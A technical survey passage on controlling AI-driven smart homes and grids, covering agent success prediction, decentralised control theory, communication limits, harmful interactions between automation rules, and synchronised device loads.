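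Better descriptions of a task help predict whether an AI system will succeed at it. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. For each of 15 language models, they trained a predictor on these ratings and on how easy each question was to guess. A preprint with the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for this method and two alternatives. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the success of coding agents from estimates of the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The table shows the AUROC for each approach.

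| Basis of the prediction | New cases from familiar tests | Entirely new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical summary of the question's text (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the questions (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Ratings of the question's demands (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Agent ability and task difficulty (Ge and colleagues) | 0.76–0.84 | 0.67–0.74 |

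Ge and colleagues' best results rely partly on the correct solution and the grading tests, which nobody has when a resident types a new request. When a language model rated the problem statement alone, the AUROC on familiar tests was 0.71 to 0.79.

None of these studies involved physical devices. Predicting how a system will behave in a newly connected house, with its own equipment and household habits, is probably like predicting results on an entirely new test. After a winter of records from the same house, the figures for familiar tests may be a better guide.

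Even an imperfect predictor can be useful when refusing a task does little harm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which GPT-3 models reformatted data. Rejecting every case with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. A home agent could likewise hand tasks it is very unlikely to complete correctly back to the resident.

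The simplest alternative is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, but the answers are usually too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 coding tasks. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work, it predicted an average success rate of 73%, but the true rate was 35%. Across the three models, estimates made before or after the work had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.64. Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models' estimates of their chances before starting a task were 13 to 41 percentage points too high.

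Across 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's stated confidence can help rank cases by risk, but developers must recalibrate it before anyone treats it as a probability.

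Training can improve these estimates too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. If the same held in a home, an agent might warn that it often mishandles requests about guests, but not that it is mishandling the current one.

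## Control with divided information and unreliable links

A system passes Kalman's test if some sequence of inputs would steer it from any state to any other. To choose and apply that sequence, a controller has to know the whole state, and its commands have to arrive. Neither is certain in an AI-driven IoT system. On the German feeder, dozens of controllers may each read only one battery or thermostat, and many readings and commands cross home networks and the internet.

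### Two controllers and one noisy meter

In the 1960s, some control theorists conjectured that proportional rules were always best when the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve, and the cost is a sum of squares. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that the conjecture fails when two controllers act on different information.

As a physical example of the counterexample, suppose the load on a cable is off target by x₀ kilowatts, where x₀ has a standard deviation of 5.

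1. A battery's controller measures x₀ exactly and changes the load by u₁. Wear on the battery costs 0.04·u₁². The load is now off target by x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
2. A second controller can change the load at no cost, but it reads x₁ from a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 1 kW. It changes the load by u₂, which leaves x₂ = x₁ + u₂.
3. The total cost is 0.04·u₁² + x₂². A designer chooses both controllers' rules in advance to make the average cost as low as possible.

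The cable is an illustration that uses the numbers from a standard test case. The table shows the average costs from *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026).

| Strategy | First controller | Second controller | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know x₀ | Does nothing | Cancels x₀ | 0 |
| First does all the work | Cancels x₀ | Does nothing | 1 |
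| Second does all the work | Does nothing | Estimates x₁ from the meter and cancels the estimate | 0.9615 |
| Best proportional rules | Removes about 4% of x₀, or about 96% (both cost the same) | Estimates x₁ and cancels the estimate | 0.96 |
| Two levels | Moves the load to 4 kW above or below target, whichever side it is on | Reads which side it is on and removes 4 kW | Below 0.3742 |

The two-level strategy performs better because the first controller's action also works as a signal. The second controller only has to tell +4 from −4, and noise in the meter reading makes it choose wrongly about three times in 100,000. A proportional rule can't do this because, although it narrows the bell curve of possible loads, the load can still take any value, and the meter can't separate values that lie close together. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*,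 call this signalling through the system's state "implicit communication".

If the load is 1 kW above target, the first controller raises it to 4 kW, and someone watching only the battery would probably report a fault.

Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists, and that it is not linear for some values of the cost and the uncertainty. Dynamic programming, the usual method for finding such rules, works backwards from the last decision. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) explains that this method does not apply here because the second controller lacks the first one's reading. The designer would have to interpret the meter's reading before choosing the first controller's rule, but the interpretation depends on that rule. According to Zhu and Başar, nobody has found an exact formula for the best pair.

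Zhu and Başar also studied a chain of three controllers in which the first two follow proportional rules. When the initial deviation has a standard deviation below about 4.7, the first controller makes nearly all of the correction in the best plan they found. Between 4.7 and 5.3, the first two share the correction, and above 5.3 the third makes almost all of it. These shifts are abrupt, so a modest change in conditions can require a completely different division of labour.

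The control theorist John Doyle objected that engineers could simply connect the two controllers. If the link is extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity, linear rules are again the best. Grover and Sahai answer that no real link meets these conditions. They cite work by Martins showing that the problem remains hard with an imperfect link, and that nonlinear rules that don't use the link can sometimes beat linear ones.

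The result also depends on how cost is measured. Rotkowitz (2006) showed in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* that linear rules are best if the designer minimises a worst-case ratio of output to disturbance instead of an average cost. Grover and Sahai consider that measure too pessimistic when engineers know how large the noise usually is. They proved that strategies with discrete levels can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor when the noise has a known bound.

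The cable can still be controlled. Dividing the information made the best strategy unknown and raised the penalty above zero, but simple rules remove most of the deviation. Even if the first controller does nothing, the second reduces the mean squared deviation from 25 to less than 1.

### Planning for two agents

Witsenhausen's problem has two decisions. For longer sequences, researchers use the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), define it for two agents by:

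- a finite set of states, including a starting state
- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible observations for each agent, and their probabilities
- a reward that depends on the states and both actions, and that the agents share
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

Each agent's policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations that agent might have made. The planning problem is to decide whether some pair of policies achieves an expected total reward of at least K.

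For example, two car chargers might share one fuse. At each step, a charger switches on or off and then gets one yes-or-no reading about its own car, so it makes its first choice without a reading. A three-step policy must specify a choice for each of seven possible histories of readings, so each charger has 2⁷ = 128 policies and the pair has 128² = 16,384 combinations. With five steps, there are 31 histories and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

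A planner rarely has to try every combination, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that no shortcut works for every case. If one agent sees the full state, the time needed to compute the best policy grows only as a power of the problem's size (the class P). If one agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. If two agents each see part of the state, the problem is NEXP-complete, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

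Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no algorithm, whether designed by a person or an AI, can solve every DEC-POMDP in polynomial time. If NEXP also differs from EXP (exponential time), as most complexity theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles whose edges must match. Each of two agents learns the position of one random square, but not the position of the other agent's square, and then names a tile for its own. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. Since 20 binary digits can describe a board about a million squares wide, a very short problem description can require a plan for about a trillion squares.

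This concerns finding the best policy in the hardest cases. A good policy for a particular street may still be easy to find, and the result doesn't limit how quickly devices can follow a policy once someone has found it.

Many installations also have structure that makes the control problem easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the state and neither agent's actions affect the other's observations or part of the state. This is still hard in the worst case, but much easier than NEXP-complete problems. Two parked cars come close to meeting these conditions, because one charger doesn't change the energy in the other car's battery, but two rooms with a shared wall don't, because heat from one warms the other.

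In a DEC-POMDP, one planner writes every policy in advance and all agents share one reward. Real neighbourhoods are harder to control because households buy their controllers from different manufacturers and want different things.

Communication between controllers can make planning much easier, provided the connection works. Bernstein and colleagues cite an algorithm that is tractable if the controllers share what they know at every step, even with a one-step delay. If they share it only every K steps, the number of states that another algorithm must consider grows doubly exponentially with K.

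### How much information control needs

Some systems drift away from their targets unless a controller keeps correcting them. In the simplest model of such a system, the deviation follows

x(k+1) = λ·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where u is the controller's correction and w is a random disturbance. If λ is greater than 1, errors grow. *Control Capacity* (2017) suggests picturing x as a binary number. With λ = 2, every digit moves up one place at each step, so digits that were too small to matter soon become large. The controller has to cancel one digit per step, and to do that it has to know what the digit is.

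The data-rate theorem makes this exact. A system with several state variables has several growth factors, called eigenvalues, one for each of its basic patterns of deviation. In the two-room house they are 0.9 for the average temperature and 0.5 for the difference between the rooms. To stabilise a linear system, the data rate R, in bits per step, must satisfy

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

where the sum includes only unstable eigenvalues, those with a magnitude of at least 1. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit the result to Nair and Evans. For a single λ of 2, the controller needs more than 1 bit per step. For 1.1 it needs about 0.14, or roughly one bit every seven steps.

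*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) describes how a controller can stabilize a system using one bit per step when λ is below 2. Suppose the controller knows that the deviation is at most C in either direction and that no disturbance exceeds B. The sensor sends only the sign of the deviation, and the controller pushes the other way by λC/2. The new deviation is then at most λC/2 + B. Over many steps this limit settles at B/(1 − λ/2), which is 2.2 times B for λ = 1.1 but 20 times B for λ = 1.9. At λ = 2 the limit keeps growing, and the sensor needs at least three possible messages per step, or about 1.6 bits.

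Stability is therefore a low standard, since a system just inside the limit may still swing widely. The data rates needed for stability are tiny. Suppose a drone's tilt error would grow by 10% every 10 milliseconds without correction. The drone needs about 14 bits a second to stay stable, while an ordinary Wi-Fi link carries millions. The data rate is unlikely to be the obstacle unless very many devices share a slow link, but the theorem assumes that every bit arrives intact.

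### Lost packets

Wireless links lose some of the data packets that devices send. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) calculated how much loss a system can tolerate. They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, and assumed that the link loses each measurement independently with probability p.

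Whenever a measurement goes missing, the old estimation error grows by a factor of λ, so its square grows by λ². Since this happens with probability p, the losses multiply the mean squared error by pλ² per step on average. The error stays bounded only if this factor is below 1, which gives

p < 1/λ²

| Growth factor λ | Bits per step must exceed | Loss must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (a cooling room) | No minimum | No limit |
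| 1.1 | 0.14 | 83% |
| 1.25 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% |

In a simulation with λ = 1.25, Sinopoli and colleagues found that when the share of measurements that arrived rose from just below the threshold to just above it, the estimation error fell by a factor of about a thousand.

The growth factor λ depends on how often the drone's sensor reports. If it reports every 10 milliseconds, λ is 1.1 and the link can lose up to 83% of the readings. If it reports every 73 milliseconds, the error doubles between readings (λ = 2) and the limit falls to 25%. Frequent readings therefore protect against loss, but only when the losses are independent. If interference blocks the link for a fifth of a second, the error grows almost sevenfold however often the sensor reports.

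A bounded average error also still allows large errors at times. With one reading every 73 milliseconds and a loss rate of 20%, the drone is within the limit. But about once every five minutes it will lose five readings in a row, and its error will grow 32-fold, which may be enough to crash a drone flying near a wall.

The formula is exact for systems with a single state variable and for larger systems with only one unstable eigenvalue. In other cases, the tolerable loss may be lower. The formula also covers only the estimate of the state, so it doesn't account for the additional effect of losing commands on their way to the motors.

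### Stable devices and old data

Most household devices are stable when left alone. A room drifts towards the outdoor temperature, a refrigerator warms to the temperature of the kitchen, and a parked car's battery keeps its charge. Neither limit is a problem for these devices, but both matter for drones, some vehicles, and fast grid functions that keep a power system stable after a disturbance. Designers can often avoid the problem in those systems by running the fastest control loop on the device itself, without a wireless link.

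For everything else, delay is the more common difficulty, because a controller that acts on old readings can destabilise a stable device. In the earlier example, a room loses 10% of its warmth every hour and the heater adds g degrees an hour for every degree below the target. If x is the room's deviation from the temperature at which it would settle, and the controller's reading is d hours old, then

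x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) − g·x(k−d)

With current readings, the room is stable for any g below 1.9. The limit falls to 1 when readings are an hour old and to about 0.65 when they are two hours old. A strong setting of 1.2 works well with current readings, reducing an error to 30% of its size after an hour, though with the opposite sign. With hour-old readings, the same setting produces swings that grow by about 10% an hour until the heater reaches its limits. The cautious setting of 0.5 used earlier is stable in all three cases, though it takes longer to settle.

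Few home systems have delays of an hour, but the same thing happens on shorter timescales when the controller reacts quickly compared with the delay. Sinopoli and colleagues treat long-delayed data as lost, because data that arrive too late are no use for control.

*CALF* (2026), which proposes a way to train controllers that takes the network into account, lists the standard remedies:

- Under a zero-order hold, an actuator keeps following its last command when a new one fails to arrive.
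- Time stamps and sequence numbers let the controller recognise readings that are old or out of order.
- A Smith predictor uses a model of the system to compensate for a known, constant delay.
- Under event-triggered control, a device sends an update only when its error passes a threshold.

These remedies can fail too. If the grid operator tells six chargers to pause and each command has a 10% chance of getting lost, all six pause only 53% of the time. In the other cases, a zero-order hold keeps at least one charger running at 11 kW. Sending every command twice raises the chance that all six pause to 94%, if the losses are independent.

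Lost commands can also make a controller's predictions wrong. If the controller's latest battery reading is half an hour old and it has ordered charging at full power since then, it can estimate the current charge by adding 5.2 kWh to the reading. If the order never reached the charger, the estimate is 5.2 kWh too high. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) models this kind of error with a controller that communicates over a wireless link with delay and data loss, and always assumes that its latest command took effect. A confirmation from the charger would let the controller correct the mistake, but confirmations can also be lost.

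### Learned controllers on wireless links

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the controller sees the current state and that its actions take effect immediately. A designer can handle a delay by treating the commands still in transit as part of the state. For a charger with 12 power settings and a delay of four steps, each original state then becomes 12⁴ = 20,736 states. *CALF* reports that this growth makes planning or learning intractable for long delays, and that methods designed for small, fixed delays fail when delays vary or packets are lost.

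The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) argues that developers should treat varying delays and losses as part of the environment that a controller learns about. A home agent trained in a simulator with a perfect network does not learn to handle the delays and losses in a real house. The survey also cites work outside reinforcement learning in which controllers designed with knowledge of the likely delays outperformed simpler ones.

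In *Actor-Identifier-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Model-Free Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Aqabakee, Behnia and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for links that lose packets in both directions. An actor chooses actions and a critic evaluates them. An identifier learns how the system responds, so engineers don't have to supply an accurate model. They demonstrated the method on two nonlinear systems and on a power-system stability problem.

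Learning of this kind is useful because accurate models of buildings and grids are often unavailable, but it cannot remove the limits imposed by data rate and packet loss. Under the assumptions of Sinopoli and colleagues, the Kalman filter already makes the best use of the measurements that arrive. If a linear system's error doubles at every step and the link randomly loses 30% of the readings, no amount of training will keep the mean squared error bounded.

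## Unplanned interactions between devices

A house can become dangerous even when its sensor readings are complete and current, every command arrives, and every device does exactly what its owner asked, because one device's action can set off another.

### Emergent behaviour and ordinary bugs

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that does not appear when its parts are examined one at a time. Bosmans, Mercelis and colleagues (2018), in *Towards evaluating emergent behavior of the Internet of Things*, use an older definition of it as actions and patterns that arise from local interactions between elements and their environment, and that nobody explicitly programmed. They compare it to a flock of birds and expect designers to want such behaviour, for example in traffic lights that adjust to one another. The definition needs tightening before anyone can test for emergent behaviour,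 because "not explicitly programmed" also describes a typing mistake in the code.

A stricter definition starts with a property that the house should always have, such as "no window is open while nobody is home", and a range of conditions, such as the weather and the residents' movements. A violation is emergent if each rule preserves the property when it runs alone under those conditions, but the rules together break it. Sixty car chargers that overload a transformer only when they all start at once would also qualify, even though none of them triggers another.

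*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes a smoke-alarm app with a bug that stops the siren moments after it starts, while there is still smoke. The app would fail this way even if it were the only one in the house. The same app is also supposed to open a water valve for the sprinklers when it detects smoke and heat, while a second app shuts off the water when a sensor detects a leak. If both run in the same house, a fire starts the sprinklers, the leak sensor gets wet, and the second app turns the sprinklers off. This failure is emergent, because each of these two functions is sensible on its own.

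### Software and physical channels

Home automation platforms such as Samsung's SmartThings and IFTTT ("if this, then that") let residents set up rules with a trigger, an optional condition and an action. Rules can interact through software. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rule that unlocks a door when a sensor detects motion, and another that sends a text message whenever the door unlocks. Rules can also interact through the physical environment without sharing any device. For example, when a heater warms a room, a thermometer there can trigger a rule that controls the windows.

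Rules can also interact through electrical wiring. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a rule that turns off a smart plug at night to save energy, and another that turns on a security camera when everyone is out. If the camera draws its power from that plug, the first rule leaves the house without surveillance, although no rule mentions turning the camera off.

Wang and colleagues collected 315,393 rules that people had published on IFTTT. About 65% could trigger another rule directly, and 3% could do so through the environment. IFTTT connects many online services, such as email, so the share that can trigger others through the environment is probably higher in a house full of heaters, lamps and sensors. The table shows the types of harmful interaction they identified, with examples based on theirs.

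| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition bypass | One rule checks a condition before acting, but another takes the same action without checking | One rule opens the window above 30 °C only if someone is home; another opens it above 30 °C regardless |
| Condition block | A rule's condition can never hold when it needs to | A rule reports motion at the door only while the alarm is armed, but motion at the door also disarms the alarm |
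| Action revert | An action triggers its own reversal | Motion turns on a light, and another rule turns off any light that comes on |
| Action conflict | Two rules send opposite commands in an unpredictable order | Motion unlocks the door at 11 p.m., just as a timer locks it |
| Action loop | An action eventually triggers itself again | Two lamps keep switching each other on and off |
| Action duplicate | The same action happens more than once | Two rules each order a dose of medicine |

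### The heater and the window

Suppose the difference between a living room's temperature and the outdoor temperature shrinks by 10% every hour without heating, and a plug-in heater without a thermostat adds 3 °C an hour. On a January afternoon, it is 0 °C outside and 12 °C in the room. The owner sets a rule to switch the heater on at two o'clock, which brings the room to about 18 °C by the time the family gets home at six. Another rule, meant for stuffy afternoons, opens a motorised window when the room passes 26 °C.

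On a mild day in April, it is 14 °C outside and the room is already at 20 °C:

1. At two o'clock the timer switches the heater on. Nobody is home.
2. The room reaches 22.4 °C at three, 24.6 °C at four and 26 °C at about a quarter to five.
3. The thermometer reports the temperature, which triggers the window rule.
4. The window opens. No rule closes it, so the empty house stays open until six.

Either rule alone would be harmless that day. Without the heater, the room would cool towards 14 °C and the window would stay shut, while the heater without the window rule would only leave the family an overheated room to come home to. On a hot July afternoon, however, the window rule alone could open a window in an empty house. That fault would lie in a single rule and not in the interaction, so whether a violation counts as emergent depends on the test conditions.

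*On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) describes the same chain and points out that a burglar who controls only the heater could use it to open the window. It suggests a condition that the window open only if a sensor detects someone at home. *IOTSAFE* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) shows how another device can defeat such a condition. A robot vacuum sets off a motion sensor, a rule treats the motion as a sign that someone is home, and the window can then open while the house is empty.

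Turning the heater off may not be enough either, because a room can keep warming afterwards. Ding and colleagues tested a rule that turned off all heating above 80 °F (26.7 °C) alongside one that opened a window above 84 °F (28.9 °C). The thermometer reported every 15 minutes, and the heating went off about 11 minutes late, at 82.4 °F. The room still reached 84 °F and stayed hot for 75 minutes.

### Why nobody can test every combination

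A house with 20 devices that each have four states has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², joint states. Testing one per second would take about 35,000 years, and each additional four-state device would multiply that time by four.

Even then, the tester could miss the interaction between the heater and the window, because it depends on what happened earlier and for how long. On the April afternoon, the window opens after three hours of heating but not after two. If each of the 20 devices can switch to any of its three other states, there are 60 possible next events and about 6 × 10¹⁷ sequences of ten events, without counting differences in the time between events.

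Timing also matters in software. Yu and Liu (2021) studied features such as rules that run at the same time or take effect late. They found nine new types of harmful interaction and confirmed them on two commercial platforms.

Bosmans and colleagues consider small laboratory trials suitable for testing a single device, but not for drawing reliable conclusions about a whole system. For whole systems, they recommend simulation, or a mixture of real prototypes and simulated devices.

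### How model checking finds a bad chain

Model checking uses a computer to search a mathematical model of the house. The model lists the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. An engineer writes the desired property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The checker follows the possible events from a starting state. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it outputs the path that led there, called a counterexample.

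Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *IoTSan*, give an example with a presence sensor, a house "mode" and a door lock. One app sets the mode according to whether the owner is home, and another unlocks the door. The checker finds this path:

| Event | Owner | Mode | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Home | Home | Locked |
| The owner leaves | Out | Home | Locked |
| The first app changes the mode | Out | Away | Locked |
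| The second app responds to the new mode | Out | Away | Unlocked |

The last state violates the property that the door is locked when nobody is home. According to its description, the second app unlocks the door only when the user asks, but its code also responds to every mode change. Although the violation requires both apps, the second app is the one that needs to be fixed.

Model checkers can leave out differences that don't affect the result. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels have 4,500 joint states. If an app only sets the thermostat to 68 °F, Celik and colleagues' tool needs just two thermostat states, 68 °F and any other setting. Nguyen and colleagues check pieces of code together only if the pieces can affect one another, which reduced the problem size by a factor of 3.4 on average.

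Symbolic model checkers can handle larger models because they use formulas to represent many states at once. Celik and colleagues cite work in which this approach handled models with more than 10²⁰ states. So although a real house with a trillion joint states can't be tested exhaustively, a computer may still be able to check all of those states in a model.

Long sequences of events still take a long time to check. For a system with five apps and ten devices, Nguyen and colleagues needed 6.6 seconds on a laptop to check sequences of up to six events, but more than 23 hours for eleven. To save memory, their tool also uses an approximation that can skip states. Even if it reports no violations, there may be some in the states it skipped or in longer sequences.

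### What the checks found

Celik and colleagues checked 65 SmartThings apps against 35 properties. Nine apps violated a property by themselves, and all nine came from outside contributors rather than the official collection, which Samsung reviews. Of 28 groups of apps, three groups, containing 17 apps in total, violated 11 properties when the apps ran together. In one group, turning off a switch changed the house's mode, and the new mode turned off the security system, the smoke detector and the heater.

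A violation can be intentional. One flagged app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor detected no water. When the researchers asked users about it, one said he used his sensor this way to know when to water his trees at Christmas.

Nguyen and colleagues checked 150 apps in 76 configurations against 45 properties and found 147 violations. They attribute 12 to failed devices or connections and 135 to interactions between apps. Among the interaction violations, 86 were unsafe physical states, and the rest were conflicting or repeated commands. One violation required four apps. When the lights went off at night, an app changed the house's mode, which unlocked the front door while people slept.

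Some of the 135 violations are not emergent behaviour in the strict sense. Seven student volunteers set up 70 of the configurations, which accounted for 97 of the violations. Five of the students thought that a thermostat app controlled a heater and an air conditioner together, although its developers intended it for one or the other. With their settings, this app alone would turn on both.

To estimate how common such problems are in people's homes, Wang and colleagues generated sets of 2 to 60 IFTTT rules, because they had no data on which rules people use together. They chose popular rules more often and checked the sets with a tool called iRuler, which flagged at least one harmful interaction in 66% of them. Duplicate actions were the most common type, and many of these may be harmless, such as turning on a light that is already on. The researchers also looked at the rules that individual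 authors had published and estimate that, leaving out duplicates, about one in five authors would have a problem if they activated at least ten of their own rules.

### From predicted to measured interactions

These checks mostly follow software events. To find physical chains, Ding and Hu built a tool, IoTMon, and applied it to 185 official SmartThings apps, 135 of which yielded usable triggers and actions. IoTMon linked an action to a trigger if both involved the same physical channel, such as temperature, smoke or motion, or the same software setting, which produced 162 chains. It rated each chain's risk by how much the chain differed from what official apps normally do. It flagged 48 chains, and the researchers judged 37 of these to be risky. The highest-scoring chain depends on a heater producing enough smoke to set off an alarm, which would then open windows and unlock doors.

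Ding and colleagues later tested such predictions on real devices. They installed 33 devices in a three-room apartment, ran them, and recorded which sensors responded. For the 21 apps in one test, IoTMon's method predicted 130 physical interactions. The researchers found 39 real ones, 17 of which the method had missed, so only 22 of its predictions were correct. (They report 91 false predictions, but that figure treats all 39 real interactions as if the method had predicted them.)

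IoTMon's method falsely predicted that the heater would set off the smoke detector. Other false predictions linked devices too far apart to affect each other. The interactions it missed were mostly side effects that the app descriptions didn't mention. For example, a coffee machine raised the humidity, and a television affected a light sensor.

The test took only two hours because the researchers measured how devices affected sensors instead of trying every combination of states. A program can combine such measurements into longer chains. However, the results may change with the seasons, and people moving around during the test can distort them. Some effects, such as smoke from an overheated toaster, are too dangerous to test.

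### Automations written by language models

Recent projects use language models to write automations and to look for conflicts between them. *AutoIOT* (2025) turns a request in ordinary language into an outline, then a detailed design, then working code. *AutoIoT* (2024), a separate project despite the similar name, generates rules from pictures of the devices, their manuals and the user's preferences. It translates the rules into a formal specification, checks them for conflicts, and has a language model rewrite any that clash.

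*AutoIoT* describes the resulting rules as conflict-free, but they can only be free of conflicts that the specification covers. In a comparison of such tools, Marghalani and colleagues list AutoIoT as not handling environmental effects, so it might accept both the heater rule and the window rule.

Marghalani and colleagues studied what a language model needs to find such conflicts itself. They gave the same model 203 rules from a testbed of 70 apartments, with and without a graph showing where devices were and what they affected. Without the graph, the model's F1 score was 0.59. (F1 combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real, and a perfect score is 1.) The score rose to 0.79 with the graph, and to 0.95 when the prompt also included solved examples. The examples made little difference without the graph.

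The model therefore mainly lacked information about the house. But the apartments had only about three rules each, and the graph has to include the relevant physical effects before the model can use them. Earlier measurements by Ding and colleagues suggest that identifying these effects is the hard part, since most of those predicted from app code and descriptions weren't real.

Residents can also make a smart home behave unexpectedly. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses language models to imitate residents in fuzz testing, which feeds a system many varied or unexpected inputs to see what fails. The study covers ten smart-home rules and three models, Llama 2 and two versions of Vicuna. These are much older and weaker than current models, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model could imitate a household.

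### What the model leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues don't model how a device changes the room, such as a heater raising the temperature. They argue that their search covers these effects anyway, because it tries all the sensor events in every order. The search would find the open window in the empty house, but it would find the same violation if the sun had warmed the room, so the result wouldn't show that the heater's timer was the cause. The search also includes impossible events, such as a room going from its lowest temperature to its highest in one step, which can cause false alarms.

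Learning creates a different problem because these tools build their models from an app's source code. Suppose a trained controller replaces the heater's timer and learns when the family usually comes home. The start time now depends on numbers that training adjusts, not on a value written in the code. If an engineer checks the controller in January and it is retrained in April, the January result may no longer hold.

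Language-model agents are even harder to check this way. Celik and colleagues' tool reports a violation whenever an app's model allows different responses to the same event in the same state, and language models' responses often vary like this. Nguyen and colleagues' tool can't handle apps that look up the available devices while running and then control them, as an agent with access to a whole house might do.

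One solution is to assume that the learned controller may switch the heater on or off at any time. If the window stays shut in an empty house whatever the heater does, retraining the heater's controller cannot change that. This assumption causes more false alarms, because the model includes actions that the controller would never choose. Celik and colleagues take a similar approach to code whose destination their tool can't determine, and it caused a false alarm for one of the 17 apps in their test suite.

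This approach still depends on an accurate model of everything else in the house. Once the window rule includes Ding and Hu's presence condition, the house would pass the check if the model left out the robot vacuum.

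## Many devices acting at the same moment

Sixty car chargers on one transformer rarely all start at once, because people come home at different times and plug in on different days. Grid operators rely on this variation when they forecast demand, but automation can remove it.

### Why large numbers usually help

A 7 kW car charger that is on with a probability of 0.1 has an average load of 0.7 kW and a standard deviation of 2.1 kW, three times the average, so a forecast for one charger is of little use. If 10,000 such chargers operate independently, their variations partly cancel. The total load averages 7 MW with a standard deviation of 7 kW × √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 210 kW, which is 3% of the average, and it would almost never exceed 8 MW. For 60 chargers on one street, the standard deviation is still 39% of the average.

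The cancelling depends on independence. If σ is the standard deviation of one charger and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

σ · √( N · (1 + (N − 1)·ρ) )

| How the 10,000 chargers behave | Average load | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independently (ρ = 0) | 7 MW | 0.21 MW |
| With a slight tendency to act together (ρ = 0.01) | 7 MW | 2.1 MW |
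| As one (ρ = 1) | 7 MW | 21 MW |

A correlation of 0.01 between chargers is too small to notice by watching two of them, but it makes the total load ten times as variable. Adding more chargers then does little to smooth the load, because the standard deviation stays near 30% of the average however large the group becomes. If all the chargers switch on and off together, the load is either zero or 70 MW.

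A synchronised load can still be predictable, though predicting it does not reduce the 70 MW that the cables have to carry. An operator who knows that every charger starts at midnight will forecast this load correctly, but one who relies on records from before the chargers had a common start time will expect only 7 MW.

### What makes devices act together

The simplest cause is a default setting that owners don't change. In the IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*, Max Zhang, an engineer at Cornell University, gives the example of thermostats that start warming the house at 6 a.m. Each house is warm when people wake up, but electricity demand spikes because so many thermostats turn on the heat at once.

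Rules meant to help the grid can also make many devices start at the same time. According to the UK government's *Regulations*, a guide for companies that sell car chargers, home and workplace chargers sold in Great Britain must come with preset charging hours outside peak times. If several manufacturers set charging to begin when the evening peak ends, their chargers will all start then unless something staggers them.

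Prices have the same effect on controllers that look for cheap electricity, because every controller on the same tariff finds the same cheapest hour. Controllers that share a forecast also make the same errors. If a weather service overestimates the night's temperature, every heating controller that uses its forecast will store too little heat, and all the heat pumps will have to catch up on the same cold morning. With separate forecasts, some of those errors would cancel.

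Copies of one trained model can act together without receiving a common signal at the time. The same model will send similar commands to two houses with similar readings, even in different towns, and a software update can change the behaviour of both overnight.

### How half a degree aligns thermostats

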